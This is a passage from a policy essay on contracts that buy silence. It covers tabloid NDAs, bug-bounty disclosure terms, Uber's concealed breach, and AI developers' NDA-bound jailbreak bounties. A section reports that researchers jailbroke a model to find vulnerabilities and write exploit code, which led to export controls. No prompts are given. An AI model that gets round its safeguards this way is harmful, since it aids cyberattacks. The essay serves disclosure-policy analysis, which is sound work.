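Gordon also cites Garfield for the claim that courts refuse to enforce NDAs only when they conceal crimes or torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), and that courts enforce even those NDAs if they are part of a settlement. The school cases suggest that the claim about settlements is too strong, since both teachers had signed their agreements as part of settlements.

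The main objection to all these proposals is that they limit freedom of contract. An adult can choose to sell her silence, and she will get less for it if courts won't enforce the promise. Gordon quotes the law professor Jeannie Suk Gersen, who warns that without an enforceable promise, many powerful people would rather defend themselves in court or in the press than settle. Some victims also want privacy for themselves. Gordon accepts that some victims would receive less money, but he thinks secrecy's harm to others outweighs that loss.

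The law professor Ian Ayres has proposed a compromise, which Hoffman and Lampmann discuss. Courts would enforce a confidential settlement only if a third party held a copy of the allegation and would release it to federal investigators if someone else complained about the same person.

The freedom-of-contract argument is strongest for victims of abuse, who may want to keep painful experiences private. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model usually has no such experience to protect. If promises to keep findings secret were unenforceable, developers would pay less for the findings, which could discourage some people from looking for flaws, but it would not expose anything personal about the finder.

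Mark Fenster, also a law professor, argues in *How Reputational Nondisclosure Agreements Fail* that agreements like these often don't work in practice, whatever courts say about them. In 2017, for example, Harvey Weinstein's former assistant Zelda Perkins broke an agreement for which she had received £250,000, and other women then came forward. USA Gymnastics was entitled by contract to $125,000 if the gymnast McKayla Maroney spoke about the abuse she had suffered, but gave up the claim after a public outcry. Suing someone for telling the truth about abuse can damage a reputation more than the disclosure itself.

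But Perkins had kept quiet for 19 years. A threat of damages can keep a seller quiet until an election or a product launch, even if nobody ever carries it out. A buyer who needs silence only until then may not care that the agreement will eventually fail.

### What a separate duty to disclose changes

A contract for silence is most vulnerable when it hides something another law requires someone to disclose, as Picton's did. AMI got into trouble because its payment fell under campaign finance law, which restricts corporate money in elections and requires campaigns to report what they receive.

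Legislatures can create such limits directly. A Florida law bars courts from issuing any order or judgment that has the purpose or effect of concealing a public hazard. For AI, the limits depend largely on which findings the law requires developers to report and which disclosures it protects.

Even a legal duty to disclose may override a confidentiality agreement only for reports to the authorities. Hoffman and Lampmann cite a case in which a settlement could not stop the US Army from reporting misconduct to law enforcement but otherwise remained enforceable. They also found that people who leak confidential information to the media and then invoke the First Amendment rarely, if ever, win. So a researcher who had sold a safety finding might be free to report it to a government agency but still owe damages for giving it to a newspaper.

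## How did software bug bounties come to include payment for silence?

Security researchers were arguing about when to publish software flaws long before most companies would pay for them. In the mid-1990s, supporters of full disclosure wanted to make flaws public because companies often ignored unpublicized ones. The companies replied that publication helped attackers exploit flaws before users had a patch, especially when a flaw was hard to fix. Coordinated disclosure was a compromise that gave companies time to prepare a fix but still ended in publication. In the 2025 conference talk *Everything Old Is New Again*, the technology lawyer Kendra Albert argues that bounty platforms have since undermined that compromise.

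### Why the deadline mattered

When the CERT Coordination Center acts as broker between the finder of a flaw and the affected companies, its policy is to publish the flaw 45 days after the first report, "regardless of the existence or availability of patches or workarounds". *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), by the pseudonymous bounty hunter binreaper, compares that policy with two others. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days, a common deadline in the industry. If the patch arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets only seven days. The Zero Day Initiative allows 120 days and promises never to keep a flaw quiet just because a company doesn't want to deal with it.

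All three deadlines apply whether or not the company cooperates. Bruce Schneier wrote in 2007, in a passage he reposted on Schneier on Security, that private reporting is "a good idea only as long as full disclosure is the threat." If the finder can never publish, the company can delay the fix indefinitely.

Bounties developed alongside this system. In 2015, 94% of the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, had no published way for an outsider to report a security hole, according to Katie Moussouris (2018) in *Statement of Katie Moussouris*, her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Moussouris had created Microsoft's first bounties and later worked as chief policy officer at HackerOne. HackerOne, launched in 2012, and its rival Bugcrowd, launched in 2011, offered companies a ready-made way to receive and sort reports and pay the finders.

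In her testimony, Moussouris described two markets for software flaws. In the offence market, governments and criminals pay high prices and want flaws to stay unfixed as long as possible so they can keep using them in attacks. Buyers in the defence market pay less, but traditionally let finders talk about a flaw once the company has fixed it, which helps the finders' careers. Under a bounty with a permanent NDA, finders receive the lower price without the publicity.

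### What a platform's contract changes

A researcher who joins a platform accepts its standard terms. Each company then adds its own policy, which generally prevails if the two conflict. *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* (Elazari, 2018) describes these as layers of "take-it-or-leave-it" terms. Once the researcher submits a report, the company has what it needs to fix the problem, and the researcher's main remaining leverage is the ability to publish.

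Confidentiality removes that leverage. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, every submission is the company's confidential information unless its programme brief provides otherwise, and "no submissions may be publicly disclosed at any time" without the company's consent. This includes reports the company rejects as duplicates or out of scope. Bugcrowd promises a reward only to the first person to report a previously unknown flaw, and only if the report leads the company to change its code or configuration. Unlike McDougal, who was paid, a researcher can therefore be bound to permanent silence and receive nothing, even when the company has decided not to fix the flaw.

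Some programmes ask for silence without offering money. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, offers no rewards through its *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* but asks researchers not to discuss "even resolved items" without its express consent.

Some bug bounty terms also transfer the rights to what researchers find. Bugcrowd's researchers assign to the platform "any and all of your Testing Results and rights thereto", where testing results are information about the flaws they find. If the law does not allow a right to be transferred, Bugcrowd instead gets a perpetual, exclusive licence that it can transfer to others. AMI's contract with McDougal was also transferable. According to binreaper, HackerOne leaves ownership with the researcher, while the French platform YesWeHack transfers it to the company once the company pays.

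binreaper argues that Bugcrowd's clause would leave a researcher who challenged the secrecy in court arguing about someone else's property. That may overstate its effect, because copyright does not protect bare facts and the confidentiality clause would silence the researcher anyway. The same section of the terms does give the company another advantage, though. It authorises Bugcrowd and its customers to publicise the results, so the company can give its own account of a flaw while the finder has to keep quiet.

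Finally, the platforms let companies veto publication. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, updated in July 2026, offer companies three settings. Under the default, a report becomes public within 30 days of a request if the company has marked it "Resolved" and neither side objects. The "Mutual Agreement" setting requires the company's formal approval. Under "Disabled", the researcher may not publish any report, including one the company has dismissed as not applicable. Bugcrowd recommends "Coordinated Disclosure" for new public programmes, but its version has no deadline, and the two sides must agree on when to publish and how much to reveal.

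| Arrangement | If the company refuses publication | If the company doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | Public after 45 days | Public after 45 days |
| Google's Project Zero, no patch | Public after 90 days | Public after 90 days |
| HackerOne, default setting | Stays private | Public within 30 days if marked "Resolved" |
| HackerOne, mutual agreement | Stays private | Finder may publish after 180 days of follow-ups, unless the programme forbids it |
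| HackerOne, disabled | Stays private | Stays private |
| Bugcrowd, coordinated disclosure | Stays private | Stays private |

HackerOne has narrowed its 180-day rule, which it calls a "Last Resort". In the 2019 version that binreaper quotes, a researcher could publish if, after 180 days, the company was "unable or unwilling" to provide a timeline for disclosure. The 2026 version applies only when the company has not responded at all, despite follow-ups from the researcher at least every 30 days, so a company can now avoid the rule by replying with a refusal. A few months before the change, binreaper had called the older rule the only one on five major platforms that let a researcher publish without permission.

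A company can also restrict publication through how it classifies a report. On HackerOne's default setting, only a "Resolved" report can become public automatically. If the company labels a report "Informative", meaning that it doesn't accept the report as a flaw needing a fix, the researcher needs the company's agreement to publish. The company can therefore tell the researcher that there is no real problem and still block publication.

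Platforms mostly enforce these rules by threatening to suspend or ban people. According to binreaper, HackerOne gives a final warning for a first unauthorised disclosure and a permanent ban for a second. Bugcrowd temporarily suspends offenders, and gives almost as many penalty points for threatening to disclose as for disclosing. For someone who earns a living from bounties, a ban could cost more than any single reward.

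None of this is essential to running a platform. By default, new programmes on the smaller platform Federacy let researchers share details after 90 days even without the company's permission, according to its help page *What is a Disclosure Policy?*

### The case for private programmes

Many bounties are private, meaning only invited researchers can take part. Bugcrowd told CSO in 2020 that 90% of its bounty programmes were invitation-only. HackerOne makes its private programmes "subject to strict non-disclosure by default" and advises anyone who intends to publish not to join one. Bugcrowd bars researchers from even revealing that a private programme exists.

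Moussouris told CSO that the commercial platforms were "perverting the entire ecosystem". She co-wrote ISO 29147, the international standard for handling reports of software flaws, which is partly meant to give users enough information to judge their risk. In her view, a company that makes non-disclosure a condition of reporting breaks the standard's process. She also pointed out that she would profit if HackerOne went public, so she was arguing against her own financial interest. Albert wants the platforms to ban agreements that require non-disclosure.

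Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder and chief technology officer, defended private programmes as a first step. He said companies often have legal, regulatory or political reasons to hesitate before inviting reports from everyone, and a private programme lets them start with a small group of researchers. "Our conclusion is that it's right for some organizations," he said. He also maintained that HackerOne's separate product for receiving unpaid reports allowed companies to follow the ISO standard.

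HackerOne also points to its record on publication. In *Hacktivity Disclosure for Private Programs*, its product manager Martijn Russchen calls "Default to Disclosure" a company value and says the platform had made more than 6,000 reports public. He was announcing a feature that let researchers in a private programme read one another's reports. This helps researchers learn from past findings and avoid repeating work, but it doesn't inform the product's users.

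Rice's defence is persuasive for researchers who accept an invitation and sign before they start looking. They know the terms, they may get access that outsiders lack, and without the programme the company might have received no reports. Companies have long hired security consultants on similar terms. OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks, which has an NDA, fits this pattern.

The defence is much weaker for someone who has already found a flaw and only wants to report it. When CSO investigated in 2020, PayPal's website sent everyone with a report to its private HackerOne programme, whose terms banned publication without PayPal's written approval. PayPal refused safe harbor to anyone who reported a flaw another way. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, carries prison sentences, so PayPal was in effect offering legal reassurance in exchange for silence. The reassurance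 was limited, because PayPal kept the right to decide "in our sole discretion" whether a researcher had followed the rules.

Some researchers refuse bounties that require silence. Jonathan Leitschuh discovered a flaw in the video-calling service Zoom that affected millions of Mac users, and Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd that required an NDA. He refused the bounty, gave Zoom 90 days to release a patch, and published the flaw when Zoom missed the deadline. Zoom then fixed it amid bad press. Kevin Finisterre turned down $30,000 from the drone maker DJI because, CSO reported, the company wanted an NDA to cover up a data breach.

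Leitschuh said such programmes left him feeling that companies were "trying to buy researcher silence". Zoom's offer met some of the criteria for catch and kill, since it would have exchanged money for control of a damaging finding. But a company that intends to fix the flaw can make the same offer by using a platform's standard terms, so the NDA alone doesn't reveal Zoom's motive. It is also hard to know how typical these cases are, since Leitschuh and Finisterre could speak only because they had refused to sign.

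### Uber's $100,000 bounty

Uber's handling of a 2016 data breach is the clearest known case of a company using a bounty programme to hide something. In 2014, a hacker had found a login key for Uber's Amazon cloud storage in publicly posted code and downloaded information about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating Uber's data security. Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, joined Uber as chief security officer in 2015 and testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data.

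In October 2016, two hackers got into the same storage in much the same way. One of them emailed Uber anonymously in November to demand money. They had data on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's license numbers. Uber paid them $100,000 that December through HackerOne, which it used for its bounty programme, according to a letter from Uber's next chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Data Security and Bug Bounty Programs* (2019).

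In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed NDAs that Sullivan had helped draft. The agreements described the hack as vulnerability research under Uber's bounty programme and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded data. The hackers first signed with pseudonyms, and Uber had them sign again after it identified them.

Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan approved new statements to the commission that the stored data was encrypted, though the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. When Khosrowshahi took over in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had not downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi discovered that they had, fired Sullivan and announced the breach that November, about a year after Uber had learned of it.

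A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a known felony. A federal appeals court upheld both convictions in March 2025. That November, it refused to rehear the case and issued an amended opinion by Judge M. Margaret McKeown, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on June 29, 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

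On misprision, Sullivan mainly argued that the NDA had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. McKeown rejected this because the anti-hacking law requires permission at the moment of access. She wrote that the hackers' crime "could not be laundered through an NDA," and that an agreement really meant to make the hack legal would have described it accurately.

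Sullivan challenged his obstruction conviction by arguing that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The court did not need to decide whether that would have been a defence, because his side conceded that Uber had such a duty, and the judges concluded that any jury that convicted him must have found that he caused Uber to violate it. An executive who arranges a company's silence can therefore be guilty of obstruction even if only the company had a duty to speak.

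Many people in the security industry objected to the ruling. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe*, argues that companies must be able to authorise access retroactively, because well-meaning researchers often find a flaw before they have permission to look. Researchers who can't be cleared afterward might keep quiet rather than risk prosecution. *How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA* (Dinzeo, 2025) reports that the Security Innovation Network, an industry group, similarly warned in a court brief that both companies and ethical hackers could become less willing to disclose flaws.

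The concern about unsolicited research is reasonable, and the ruling does not protect a researcher who accesses a system before getting permission. But retroactive permission would be a poor solution. McKeown noted that if companies could change the terms afterwards, they could also withdraw permission from a researcher who had followed the rules the day before. Hackers could also steal data and demand a bounty agreement as part of the ransom. McKeown left open whether a bounty programme can authorise access in advance, which is how such programmes normally try to protect researchers. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy would not have covered the hackers in Sullivan's case, who took millions of people's data and demanded money.

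Uber's deal had most of the features of catch and kill. The hackers gave up their freedom to talk in return for money, Uber benefited from their silence, and the false description in the NDA is strong evidence that Uber intended to hide the breach. The deal was closer to hush money in one respect, because Uber paid the hackers itself and HackerOne only handled the payment. Deleting the data also gave Uber's customers some protection, although they couldn't take precautions against a theft they hadn't heard about.

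As in the tabloid cases, paying for silence was not itself the crime. Sullivan was in trouble because a federal agency was already investigating Uber and because the people he paid had committed a felony. If an honest researcher had reported the exposed key without downloading personal data, and no agency had been investigating, Uber could have paid for an NDA with far less legal risk.

### Does secrecy protect users?

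Companies defend secrecy partly by arguing that it keeps flaws from attackers. That argument depends on whether companies fix flaws promptly without public pressure, and on how likely someone else is to find a flaw before it is fixed.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) examined the first point using records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. It estimated that public disclosure of a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers were quicker than makers of closed software.

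The study was observational, so the flaws that became public early may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Its data also predate the big bounty platforms. But CERT's deadline probably applied to some of the flaws that were still secret, and companies may have hurried to meet it. In that case, comparing those flaws with public ones would understate how much the prospect of publication speeds up patching.

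Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw. One of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart for the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 working exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits used flaws that were unknown to the software's makers when they were found. Ablon and Bogart checked which flaws had since become public and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. The flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years after their initial discovery.

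In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris got a much higher figure from more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They looked for separate reports of the same flaw and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the share was about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

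The studies' estimates differ partly because they sampled different flaws. RAND's flaws came from skilled specialists who had reason to choose ones that others would miss, while Herr and his co-authors studied popular software that many people were inspecting, some of them for bounties. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody, so both estimates may be too low.

Even the lower estimate is a problem for a company that hides many flaws. Suppose it hides ten, and each has the same independent chance of rediscovery. At RAND's rate, there is about a 44% chance that someone else will find at least one within a year. At the rates in *Taking Stock*, the chance is between 80% and 89%.

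Both estimates describe a period when people did most of the searching, and AI systems can now search code far faster and more cheaply. Two people who run similar models on the same program are also more likely to find the same flaw than two people with different training and habits who search by themselves. Both changes should make rediscovery more common, at least for the kinds of flaw that AI is good at finding. But AI also finds many flaws that people had missed, and if there are enough of them, any particular flaw might still go unnoticed for years. No comparable estimate for 2026 seems to exist yet, so the 2017 percentages are only a rough guide and are probably too low for popular software.

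Secrecy is more dangerous for users when flaws are rediscovered more often, since the second person to find a flaw may be an attacker. But frequent rediscovery does not necessarily make the secret harder to keep. If the second finder is a researcher who reports the flaw through Bugcrowd, the company can mark the report as a duplicate, pay nothing and still forbid publication.

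## What do AI developers' bounty contracts let researchers say?

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, but only if the finder has signed an NDA with no published end date. Anthropic also accepts reports of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, through a newer channel that requires no NDA and pays nothing. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes. None of these programmes clearly offers researchers both payment for a serious jailbreak and the freedom to talk about it.

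### Paid bounties for biological jailbreaks

OpenAI's biology bounty began as a series of short contests. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biosafety questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for a single prompt that got answers to five questions without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000.

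Applicants tell OpenAI their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign the NDA. OpenAI described the NDA's coverage in the same words for both contests: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Completions are the model's answers. Communications would presumably include OpenAI's replies, so a researcher whose submission OpenAI rejected could not publish the rejection or reveal how long it took. OpenAI's public descriptions include no end date for the confidentiality and no procedure for requesting permission to publish, though the NDA itself may include either.

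Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The top reward was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Participants apply to Anthropic and join through HackerOne. Anthropic gives them free access to a copy of its most advanced model. They try to get it to answer a fixed set of harmful biological questions in detail, despite Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's automated filters for blocking such answers.

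Anthropic publishes more of its confidentiality terms than OpenAI does. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they are in it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not reveal "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)", the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models they tested or the names of other participants. The published terms set no deadline for Anthropic to decide whether to consent. Anthropic may use, share or publish participants' submissions indefinitely.

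Anthropic grades submissions on an internal rubric at its sole discretion, so, as on Bugcrowd, a participant can go unpaid and still have to stay silent.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's ban also covers jailbreaks that a researcher found before joining. The programme's stated aims include giving people a central, legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public, so Anthropic evidently expects some participants to bring jailbreaks they already know about. If the ban covers earlier discoveries, a researcher who joined to collect a reward for one would be selling control of an existing finding. That would be closer to what McDougal did than accepting an invitation to look for new jailbreaks would be.

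### What the general programmes accept

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty. It mostly covers agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. For example, OpenAI will pay for a report that an attacker's text can take over someone's agent and make it leak private data, as long as the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people interested in them to its private campaigns.

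OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500 and follows the rules of the company's security bounty, with some additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In a 2024 version of those rules, OpenAI required researchers to keep flaws confidential until its security team authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. This target is weaker than a deadline, but researchers could cite it if OpenAI still required silence a year later.

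*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counted six rewarded reports in the programme and a recent average payment of $250, the minimum. Its author thought the most likely explanation for these low figures was that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust. But OpenAI might also be rejecting reports to save money, and outsiders can't check because it doesn't publish what it rejects or why.

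Both companies are more open about ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' accounts. Under its disclosure policy, OpenAI (2025) asks finders to stay quiet while it works on a fix, then sets a timeline with them for publishing. Anthropic says in its security bounty that it supports researchers' right to publish, though they must wait for its written confirmation. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

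OpenAI also pays more for these flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised its security rewards in November 2026. The new maximum is more than three times what OpenAI offers for a universal biological jailbreak. This appears to be the latest change to either company's bounties, and it didn't alter the terms for jailbreaks.

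OpenAI is evidently willing to pay large sums for flaws that it expects the finder to publish one day, so there must be another reason for its strict NDA on biological jailbreaks. One possible reason appears in its 2024 security rules, which excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000 for flaws such as agents that take harmful actions or leak sensitive data, but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Google says this is because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write. SpaceXAI refers people to an email address from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

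These companies exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, so they don't buy anyone's silence about them. A researcher who has signed nothing can publish, but publishing before a fix could help attackers, and the testing may have broken the developer's usage policy. A careful researcher who gets no reply may therefore say nothing, and the public then learns no more than it would have under an NDA.

### How one report took Claude Fable 5 offline

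On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

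The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a reason to play the problem down, but it also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

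The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which made the model slightly less useful than it was at launch.

Losing a flagship model for nearly three weeks just after launch would cost a developer far more than the $50,000 it might pay a finder. The developer would therefore have good reason to want the next report kept quiet, even if it considered the jailbreak harmless. An NDA for bounty hunters might not have kept this report quiet, since it came from another company's researchers.

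Hiding a jailbreak from the government could also seriously harm a developer if officials found out later. After the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" quickly when it identified significant jailbreaks. That promise should make it harder to use an NDA to keep a serious finding from officials, but it is voluntary, and Anthropic would presumably decide which jailbreaks are significant.

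### A channel without an NDA

Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Researchers may tell other affected developers about the jailbreak, and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no deadline, so when a researcher can publish may depend largely on how Anthropic responds if the researcher wants to publish sooner than it does.

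| Programme | Jailbreaks it accepts | Top reward | Who can join | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal, biological | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | No published date |
| Anthropic Model Safety | Universal, biological | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | With Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic cyber channel | Cyber, in Fable 5 | None | Anyone | After coordinating timing with Anthropic |
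| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | None | $7,500 for other flaws | Open to the public | When OpenAI authorises it |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than biological ones because the government's intervention gave it an urgent reason to demonstrate a credible process. The timing supports them, but the two kinds of jailbreak also differ. Cyber defenders can use a vulnerability report to fix the software, and Anthropic points to the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. That case is harder to make for instructions on building a biological weapon, because the human body can't be patched like software. This is a good reason to keep the dangerous answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't say that a jailbreak existed.

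### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

The Fable 5 dispute was partly about severity, and the industry had no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level comes from adding up scores on four questions:

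- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find Log4Shell then. Every scanner detects it today, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

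This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but Anthropic had just made the same argument in its own defence. If other models really could do everything that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, the report that led to the model being taken offline would score at or near the bottom of the scale.

The fourth question, on discoverability, matters most for secrecy. A technique gets the top score if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The lower score is reasonable because attackers can't easily use a technique they haven't heard of. But it means the same jailbreak can look more severe if its finder publishes it than if they agree to stay quiet. If developers fix the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, a cooperative finder may wait longer for a fix.

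The draft limits a developer's discretion to play down a jailbreak. Whoever assigns the final level can set it above the calculated score, for example if the flaw will take a long time to fix, but not below it. The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it doesn't apply to the paid biological programmes.

### Do the NDAs protect the public or the developers?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that people who find a dangerous jailbreak should keep it secret while the developer fixes it, but they object that the NDAs go much further. Because Anthropic's covers jailbreaks that have already been fixed and OpenAI's has no stated end, they argue that the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Policymakers and users can't find out how often the safeguards fail or how quickly the companies respond.

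The NDAs may also stop a finder from warning other developers. The two authors say it is legally unclear whether a participant could report a jailbreak to every company whose models it affects. Anthropic expressly allows such warnings in its security bounty and its cyber channel, so it could easily have allowed them in its biological programme too. Developers can still pass on warnings themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have an information-sharing agreement through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but the developer decides whether to share a finding, not the finder.

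The developers also grade the jailbreaks, usually on rubrics that outsiders can't see. A low grade saves the developer money and lets it keep claiming that its safeguards have held up. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at many of the companies but still finds that they dispute the severity of its reports and set their own timetables for fixes. An independent researcher under an NDA is in a weaker position because he can't publish the evidence for other experts to judge.

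The rules of Anthropic's security bounty give an email address for reporting jailbreaks, which researchers can use without joining a private programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to safely report a biological jailbreak. But Anthropic does not clearly extend the security bounty's promise of legal protection to people who test for jailbreaks.

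The developers' best argument is still that a published biological jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic warns that jailbreaks could have more serious consequences as models improve, and nobody in this debate wants researchers to post one before the developer has a fix.

Developers can also argue for keeping a jailbreak secret after they patch it, because it may never be completely fixed. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If a developer blocks one version of a technique but close variants still work, publishing the original would give attackers a useful starting point.

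Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that fixes needn't take long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them, because Anthropic had an effective block ready within about two and a half weeks. But that jailbreak was narrow, the government was applying enormous pressure, and the fix made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. A universal jailbreak could well take longer to fix.

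Even if a technique stays dangerous for years, the developer only needs to keep the technique itself secret. A researcher could say that she found a universal jailbreak in May and that the developer blocked it in July without helping anyone repeat it. Attackers would learn little from this, since Anthropic already says publicly that its models will have jailbreaks, but the public would learn something about how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's terms forbid researchers from disclosing even this much, and OpenAI's appear to do the same. The danger of misuse therefore justifies only part of what the NDAs cover.

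Participants also know the terms before they start, as in private software bounties. In return for accepting them, they get a chance at a large reward, and Anthropic's participants see a set of questions that would be dangerous to publish. Some of Anthropic's contests have tested safeguards it hadn't yet released, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Any company would want to keep that kind of work confidential.

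Researchers can refuse to take part, and some do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." When a skilled tester refuses, the developer loses their help and may learn of the next jailbreak from social media. As with the tabloid contracts, a participant's consent does not help people outside the deal.

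OpenAI and Anthropic keep the right to publish flaws they find in other people's software, but neither publicly offers its biological bounty hunters a comparable right. OpenAI reserves the right to disclose such flaws when it decides that doing so is in the public interest. Anthropic will cut its usual disclosure deadline for high-severity flaws from 90 days to 30 starting in January 2027, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*.

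Some of this difference is reasonable. People who run vulnerable software often have to install a patch themselves, so they need to know about the flaw. A developer can usually block a jailbreak on its own servers, which protects users without their doing anything. But users may still want to know how often the developer has to do this before they trust its next claim that a model is safe to release.

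## How else could a safety finding be bought and withheld?

Bounties pay outsiders who look for flaws. Developers also deal with evaluators who need access to their models, testing companies they could buy, their own employees, and people who say a product has hurt them. Any of these may hold a safety finding, and a contract can limit what they say about it. The documented cases mostly involve developers controlling information they already held or had helped produce. A secret purchase by a broker or insurer on a developer's behalf is still only a possibility.

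### Evaluation contracts

Third-party evaluators often need early access to a model or to a developer's internal records, and they accept limits on publication to get it. This gives the developer some control over the findings before anyone knows what they will be.

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, takes no payment for its evaluations. Donors fund it, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses "significant free tokens", which are in effect free credit for running the companies' models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

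Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks developers should pay evaluators a fair market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) prohibits Apollo from accepting fees that depend on the outcome, grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and work that would misrepresent its results. The norms don't cover whether a developer may review or block a publication, so that presumably depends on each contract.

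An evaluator that charges fees may worry about losing a client, and METR has a similar reason to worry about losing access. METR writes in a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", but it stands by its conclusions.

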